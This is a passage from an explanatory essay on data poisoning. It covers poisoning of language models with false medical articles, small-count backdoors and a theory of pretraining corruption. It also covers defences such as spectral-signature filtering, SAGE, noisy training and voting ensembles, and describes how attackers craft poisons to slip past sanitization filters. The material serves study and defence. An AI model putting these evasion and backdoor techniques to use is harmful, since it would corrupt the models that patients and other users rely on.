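An attacker who wants a model to repeat something false may not need a trigger. For example, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles and put them into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. One example, according to the team's medical centre, NYU Langone, was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

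In the best-known study, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the study as saying that this took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and that harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this measured how often the models gave harmful completions to adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers. The quoted sentence does not make clear whether the rise was 4.8 percentage points or 4.8 per cent of the original rate, which could be a much smaller change.

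Either way, the effect is much weaker than that of the backdoor, which turned nearly all the text after the trigger into nonsense. Tangermann's headline says that "the whole thing becomes compromised", which greatly overstates a rise of this size. NYU Langone's summary is also misleading in saying that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Outsiders cannot change the text OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, so the researchers must have poisoned models they trained themselves.

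Clean data plays a different part in the two studies, although both report a tiny share of poison. The false articles about vaccines had to compete with all the accurate ones in the Pile, as in the example of 250 documents against 10,000. The number of articles needed should therefore grow with the amount of accurate text on the subject, and a rare disease should be an easier target than vaccination. Alber and colleagues' result comes from one size of training set, so it doesn't show that 2,000 articles would have the same effect on a set ten times as large.

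The lack of a trigger also makes the harm harder to contain, because any patient who asks about vaccines could receive a false answer, whereas a backdoor does nothing until someone supplies the right phrase. The harm can also occur without an attacker, since TechSpot points out that the finding applies to misinformation people have already put online for other reasons. According to the *Clinical Practice* review, about 27 per cent of the medical concepts in the Pile came from unmoderated web sources.

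The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. If a benchmark has few questions about the poisoned subject, wrong answers to those questions will barely lower the overall score.

### Checking answers against a table of medical facts

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output rather than its training data. Their method compares each statement in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags statements that the graph doesn't support. The method works with any language model and runs on ordinary computers.

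According to the review, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages in tests, and 81.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The review also gives a combined score, the F1, of 85.7 per cent. The F1 calculated from the other two figures is 86.3, so one of the three is probably a misprint.

These figures depend on how common harmful passages were in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the check must have flagged about 21 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital system where only one passage in 100 is harmful, about 24 out of 25 warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might soon ignore them. The check could still be useful if it sent flagged answers to a slower review instead of interrupting the doctor.

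There is less evidence about whether later training would fix these models. The software company Amplyfi reports that supervised fine-tuning, careful prompting and giving the model reference documents were all not enough in the study. This summary is second-hand and gives no figures, but it is plausible. Fine-tuning on general instructions would leave most false claims about a particular vaccine uncorrected, whereas Souly and colleagues' clean examples directly addressed the bad behaviour.

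### Where the share still matters

Research from 2026 suggests that share remains the right measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a share $\varepsilon$ of its tokens corrupted. They compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text and found that the relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

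$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which ordinary theory does not predict. At the best parameters for clean text, a small change to the parameters barely changes the loss. If the poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a tenth of the poison should raise the loss by a hundredth as much.

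Halder and colleagues trace the difference to rare, extreme examples, which carry real information in natural data. Suppose training limits the influence of any one example to a level $\tau$. A low limit discards some of that information, causing an error of about $\tau^{-\beta}$, and a high limit lets in more poison, causing an error of about $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two errors balance when $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Damage grows with the square of the error, which gives

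$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, $a$ is 1, so a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage instead of a hundredth. The researchers proved this for a simplified model and hypothesize a connection to real language models. In their experiments, both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training length, so no single curve applies to all models.

These results don't contradict the study of 250 documents, because Halder and colleagues didn't test a backdoor and used larger shares of poison. Every sentence of clean text counteracts random corruption, but it doesn't weaken a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. A project like Poison Fountain would achieve practically nothing by adding 250 documents to a corpus of billions.

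### From language models to classifiers

The same distinction helps predict when the result should carry over to other supervised models. The CLIP experiments showed a similar pattern. When there were enough poisons, extra clean pairs hardly weakened the backdoor, although the smallest model never learned it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a nearly constant number of poisons to be enough for a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, provided that the model is large enough and the number is well above the threshold.

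Attacks without a trigger are different because honest examples counteract the poison, as genuine sales did in the shop's records. The success of these attacks depends on the ratio of poisoned examples to the honest examples that counteract them.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a paper from January 2026, overlooks this difference. It states that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in medical AI regardless of the size of the training set. In its hypothetical example, an insider at a hospital network adds 250 poisoned scans to a million, and the software begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. This attack has no artificial trigger, so if the million scans include many correctly labelled cancers from the same groups, those scans would counteract the poison, and 250 might be far too few. The insider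 would have a better chance with a small mark that appears on no genuine scan, but would then also have to get the mark onto each patient's scan.

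## How well filtering, noisy training and voting ensembles protect a model

The hospital in the last example could try to find the 250 poisoned scans and delete them before training. If that failed, it could limit how much any one scan affects training, or train many models on separate sets of scans and combine their predictions by vote. Researchers have tested these defences on image classifiers, and each one means losing some clean data, accuracy or both.

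### Removing outliers

Sanitization removes suspicious examples from a training set. Most filters look for outliers, because an example that closely resembles the clean data usually has little effect on the model. In the six-number classifier, the poison was a 7 in class A, whose other members were 1, 2 and 3. A filter that drops the member farthest from the class mean would remove the 7 and return the threshold to 5.

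*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compared five automatic filters. Each scores every training example and discards those with the highest scores, for instance the top 5 per cent of each class.

| Filter | An example gets a high score if it is far from |
|---|---|
| Centroid | the mean of its class |
| Slab | the mean of its class, measured only along the line between the two class means |
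| Loss | the answer of a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | its fifth-nearest neighbour |

A filter like this usually discards more clean examples than poisoned ones. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the filter drops 5 per cent, at least 400 of the 500 dropped examples are clean.

### Spectral signatures

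Ordinary photographs vary so much that a small sticker rarely makes one an outlier. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore looked for outliers in the features of a network already trained on the poisoned data. Such a network has learned to rely on the trigger, so the trigger has a much larger effect on the features than on the pixels. The method has five steps:

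1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisons.
2. For each class, compute the features $\phi(x_i)$ of every image and their mean $\bar\phi$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the features of that class vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "bird", but 50 of them are aeroplanes with a trigger. Suppose also that each group's features have a variance of 1 in every direction and that the two groups' means are 12 units apart. The variance of the whole class along the line between the means is $1+0.05\times0.95\times12^2\approx7.8$, so $v$ points along that line. A bird then scores about 1.4 on average, and a poisoned image about 131.

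Poisons are harder to find when there are fewer of them. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups almost completely if the squared distance between the groups' means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. In the example, a distance of 11 is enough for this guarantee with 50 poisons, but with five the distance would have to be about 35.

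The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images added to one class. In the 16 main runs, the trigger worked on 74 to 99.9 per cent of test images before filtering. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the network gave marked images the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data did.

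A developer doesn't know which class contains the poisons, so the method removes images from every class. The number removed from each is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the developer expects. If the developer expects at most 250, the method removes 375 images from each of ten classes. At least 3,500 of the removed images are clean, about 7 per cent of the training set, but accuracy hardly changed in the tests.

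The filter did much worse against the hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisons have correct labels and no visible patch. Saha and colleagues made the test easier by applying the filter only to the class that contained the poisons, where it flagged 135 of the 900 images. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the 100 poisons, whereas a random choice of 135 images would have included about 15. The researchers saw little separation between the features of the poisons and those of the clean images.

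Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of data, including program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). In that study, every attack tested on models that process code succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

### Starting from two known poisons

*SAGE* describes a filter for developers who have already caught a few poisons. On CIFAR-10, it normally starts from 22 images that an expert has checked, with two clean images from each class and two poisons. These are too few to train a classifier, so the method only compares images with one another, using features computed by a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes.

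The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their features. Let $G$ be the set of checked images, with $g_j=1$ for a poison and $g_j=0$ for a clean image. Every other training image $i$ gets the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

and the filter removes it if the score is at least 0.5. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. With $\tau=13$, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.6 to the 20 clean images. Each poison then counts $e^{3.9}\approx49$ times as much as a clean image, and the score is 0.83. If the similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and the image would stay.

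The tests covered feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, each with 500 poisons. In every setting, the filter found an average of at least 480 poisons. It removed between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent of the training set, and 35 to 51 per cent of the removed images were clean. After filtering, no attack succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time, compared with up to 100 per cent without a defence.

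The filter may not account for all of the fall in attack success. In one of the gradient-matching tests, an older filter called Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons on average, yet the success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell by about five points with either filter, which is a lot for removing so few images. Perhaps the retrained networks differed from the undefended ones in some other way. The number of poisons found is therefore better evidence for the method than the success rates are.

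The filter did less well in harder tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six. Four backdoor attacks with correct labels worked on 90 to 94 per cent of marked images before filtering and on 13 to 46 per cent afterwards.

Finding the two poisons to start from could also take a lot of work. If 1 per cent of the training set is poisoned, an inspector who picks images at random must check 200 on average to come across two. Inspectors who miss 86 per cent of such poisons, as the professional annotators mentioned earlier did, would need to check about 1,400. The method is more useful after an incident, when investigators have already found some of the attacker's files.

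### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues tested earlier attacks against five filters, and none got past them. They then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error on the Enron e-mails from 3 to 24 per cent. On a set of film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

The six-number classifier shows how poison can avoid looking unusual. The attacker adds four poisoned examples with the value 4 to class A, instead of one with the value 7. The class mean becomes 3.14 and the threshold 5.57, so the target at 5.5 is still classified as A. The member of class A farthest from the mean is now the legitimate 1. If the filter removes it, the threshold rises to 5.75, which helps the attacker.

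An attacker can also get poisons past a filter by placing them close together. A nearest-neighbour filter that scores each example by its distance to the fifth-nearest example gives six identical poisons a score of zero, however far they are from the rest of the data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, an attacker can put all the poisons at two points without losing effect.

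A centroid filter is harder to fool this way, because a few poisons barely move the mean of a large class. For such filters, the researchers treated the limit on each score as a constraint and searched for the most damaging poisons within it. One of their attacks first chooses a bad model that fits the clean training data well but makes many errors on test data, then looks for poisons that would lead training to this model. The bad model also fits the poisons well, so a filter for high-loss examples misses them.

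The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method, and the classifiers were linear. The filters checked only statistics, so people might notice something odd about the poisoned e-mails. But the study shows that a filter's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows the filter.

For deep networks, Geiping and colleagues found that filters did hardly better than random guessing against gradient matching, because the features of the poisons were as spread out as those of clean images. *SAGE* later showed that different features, together with known examples, can reveal many of these poisons. Its filter relies on the poisons resembling one another, but *SAGE* doesn't test it against attackers who plan for it, and leaves tests with more varied poisons to future work.

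### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A developer who can't find the poisons can try to reduce their influence on training. The usual method comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training set. The method limits how much any single record, including a poisoned one, can change the model.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$ in the batch $B$. The developer shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and then adds random noise $z$ to the sum:

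$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}g_i\,\min\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\big)+z\Big)$$

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned example with a gradient of length 50. The poisoned example can cancel out the gradients of 50 clean examples, half the batch, but clipping gradients to a maximum length of $C=1$ reduces this to one.

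Clipping does little against many poisons that each make a normal-sized contribution in the same direction. Suppose each batch of 100 examples contains one such poison, with a pull of 1. Over 10,000 training steps, the poisons' pulls add up to 10,000. Independent noise partly cancels out over time, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 per step adds up to only about 500. To hide the poison, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 100 per step, which is as large as the combined pull of all 100 examples in a batch if they pulled in the same direction. Noise that large would also hide what the model could learn from rare but honest examples.

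Differential privacy also guarantees a limit on the effect of poisoning. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, and adding or removing $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise. With $\epsilon=0.1$, ten poisoned examples could raise the chance of a particular mistake from 1 per cent to no more than 2.7 per cent. With 100 poisoned examples the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of that mistake.

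Even when the guarantee is too loose to be useful, noise can weaken an attack in practice. Geiping and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the images poisoned by gradient matching. Enough noise to bring the attack's success rate below 15 per cent lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They note that private training is even harder on ImageNet. Few developers would accept such a loss to guard against an attack that may never happen.

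A developer can choose the amount of noise by weighing the model's performance without an attack against a proven limit on the damage from one. Bose and colleagues do this by minimising $b+\kappa c$, where $b$ is the expected loss without an attack, $c$ is an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause, and $\kappa$ is the weight the developer gives to the attack. Most earlier guarantees, unlike these limits, assume that the attacker places all the poison before training starts, which is unrealistic for a model that keeps learning from its users.

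Regularization, which penalises large weights, is another common way to limit each example's influence, but Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make a model more vulnerable. Once a support vector machine fits a poisoned example well enough, that example stops affecting the decision boundary. A strongly regularized machine may never fit the example that well, so the example continues to shift the boundary.

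### Letting 250 models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presented a defence that guarantees individual answers without requiring the developer to find any poisons. It splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a poison can affect only one model. It then gives the answer that most of the models choose.

Suppose 250 models classify a road sign, and 150 vote "stop", 90 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote for other signs. Each example an attacker adds or removes can change one model completely and move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After 29 such changes, "stop" still leads by at least 121 votes to 119. After 30, the two can tie at 120.

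In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the votes for another class $c'$. The answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted and deleted examples is at most

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The classes are numbered, and the class with the lower number wins a tie, so $\mathbb{1}$ adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie. In the example, $\rho$ is 29 if "speed limit" has the lower number and 30 if "stop" does. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may land in a different part. A limit of 29 therefore covers 14 altered images.

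The proof depends on how the method splits the data. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of each image and use the remainder after division by 250 to choose its part, so the choice depends only on the image itself. If the method assigned examples to parts in turn, one extra example at the start would move all the others to different parts and could change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random starting values, so that the same data always produce the same model.

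According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If a sticker hides so much of a stop sign that even clean models misread it, the vote can't help. The guarantee is only that poison did not change the answer, which can still be wrong.

### How many poisons the vote withstands

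The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
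| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are simple enough to learn from a few dozen examples, so the voting method can use thousands of models. On CIFAR-10, the vote of 50 models was about 22 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in the spectral-signature experiments. Using 250 models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because models that are usually wrong rarely produce a clear majority.

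Nine insertions are about 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas most of the attacks in earlier sections used 500 poisons. The guarantee gives the developer no assurance against that many, but an attack of that size could still fail. The guarantee allows for an attacker who takes over one model with each poison, and real attacks may be much less efficient.

Voting ensembles would also be hard to apply to language models. A vote of $k$ models cannot withstand more than $k/2$ changes, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would need about 500 models that nearly all agreed, each trained on one five-hundredth of the text. Votes would also be hard to count, because models that write whole sentences rarely give identical answers. For classifiers, training many small models need not take longer than training one large one, but every prediction requires running all of them.

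Protection is much easier if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator might. All the models can then learn features from the complete set of unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models withstood 392 changed labels for half the test images, with 89.0 per cent accuracy. On traffic signs, 400 models withstood 176, with 95.8 per cent accuracy. This method offers no guarantee against clean-label attacks, which alter the images themselves.

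Later research has improved the guarantees while still using voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each example in several models, following a fixed pattern. A poisoned example can then affect more than one vote, but the ensemble can withstand the same number of poisoned examples while giving each model more training data.

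### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the number of poisoned examples any defence can withstand depends on how much clean data the task needs. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input reliably, then with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. The conjecture leaves open the constant factor in this limit.

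Suppose only one photograph in 1,000 shows a particular sign, and nothing else in the training set helps to identify it. A training set of 50,000 photographs would contain about 50 of the sign. If an attacker gives all 50 the same wrong label, the data will be the same as if that label were correct, so no learner could tell the difference.

Wang and colleagues generalize this argument using the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two data sources give to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell the sources apart with reasonable confidence. An attacker has to change about $\delta N$ of $N$ examples to make one source look like the other. When fewer examples carry the useful information, the learner needs more data and the attacker has to change fewer examples.

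They proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, as with the rare sign, each input has its own label, and the other inputs reveal nothing about it. In the second, the learner can already sort the inputs into groups and only has to match each group to its label. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points. Real photographs fit none of these exactly. The proofs also assume that the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as add them.

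If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split $N$ examples into $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to train a good model. The number of poisons that the vote withstands then grows in proportion to $N/n$, as does the maximum that any defence could withstand. Ordinary training has no such protection, so it may fail with far fewer poisons.

The conjecture also suggests improving the vote by finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues used more varied data augmentation, after which each model needed only half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. They could therefore use more models, which roughly doubled the number of poisons withstood on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs at similar accuracy, though given the low starting figures above, the number is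 still only a few dozen.

The conjecture applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it therefore overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks, because poisoned examples that change the model's answer on one input may not change its answer on another. The figures for the voting ensemble are conservative in the same way, since Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole poisoning budget against each test image separately.

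### Records of origin and official requirements

Spectral signatures, trimmed regression and voting all leave the developer to estimate how many poisoned examples there might be. Records of where each example came from make that estimate easier. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can count its examples, delete them and retrain. With a voting ensemble, only the models that learned from those examples need retraining. But records can't show that an example is harmless, because a trusted supplier may have unknowingly collected poisoned pictures.

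The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these risks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published in March 2025. It distinguishes poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, targeted poisoning, backdoors and direct tampering with a model. The guidance describes defences and their limits, but it is voluntary and sets no test that developers must pass.

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from four countries published *AI Data Security*, which is also non-binding but more practical. It advises developers to record where their data came from, keep a signed, unalterable log of changes, and check files against cryptographic hashes. It also warns about expired domains in web datasets.

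Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It doesn't specify a particular defence or how many poisoned examples a system must withstand, so a developer could not show compliance simply by quoting a figure like those in the table above.

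The EU has postponed this duty. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Ordinary spam filters and shop prices are not on the high-risk list. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.
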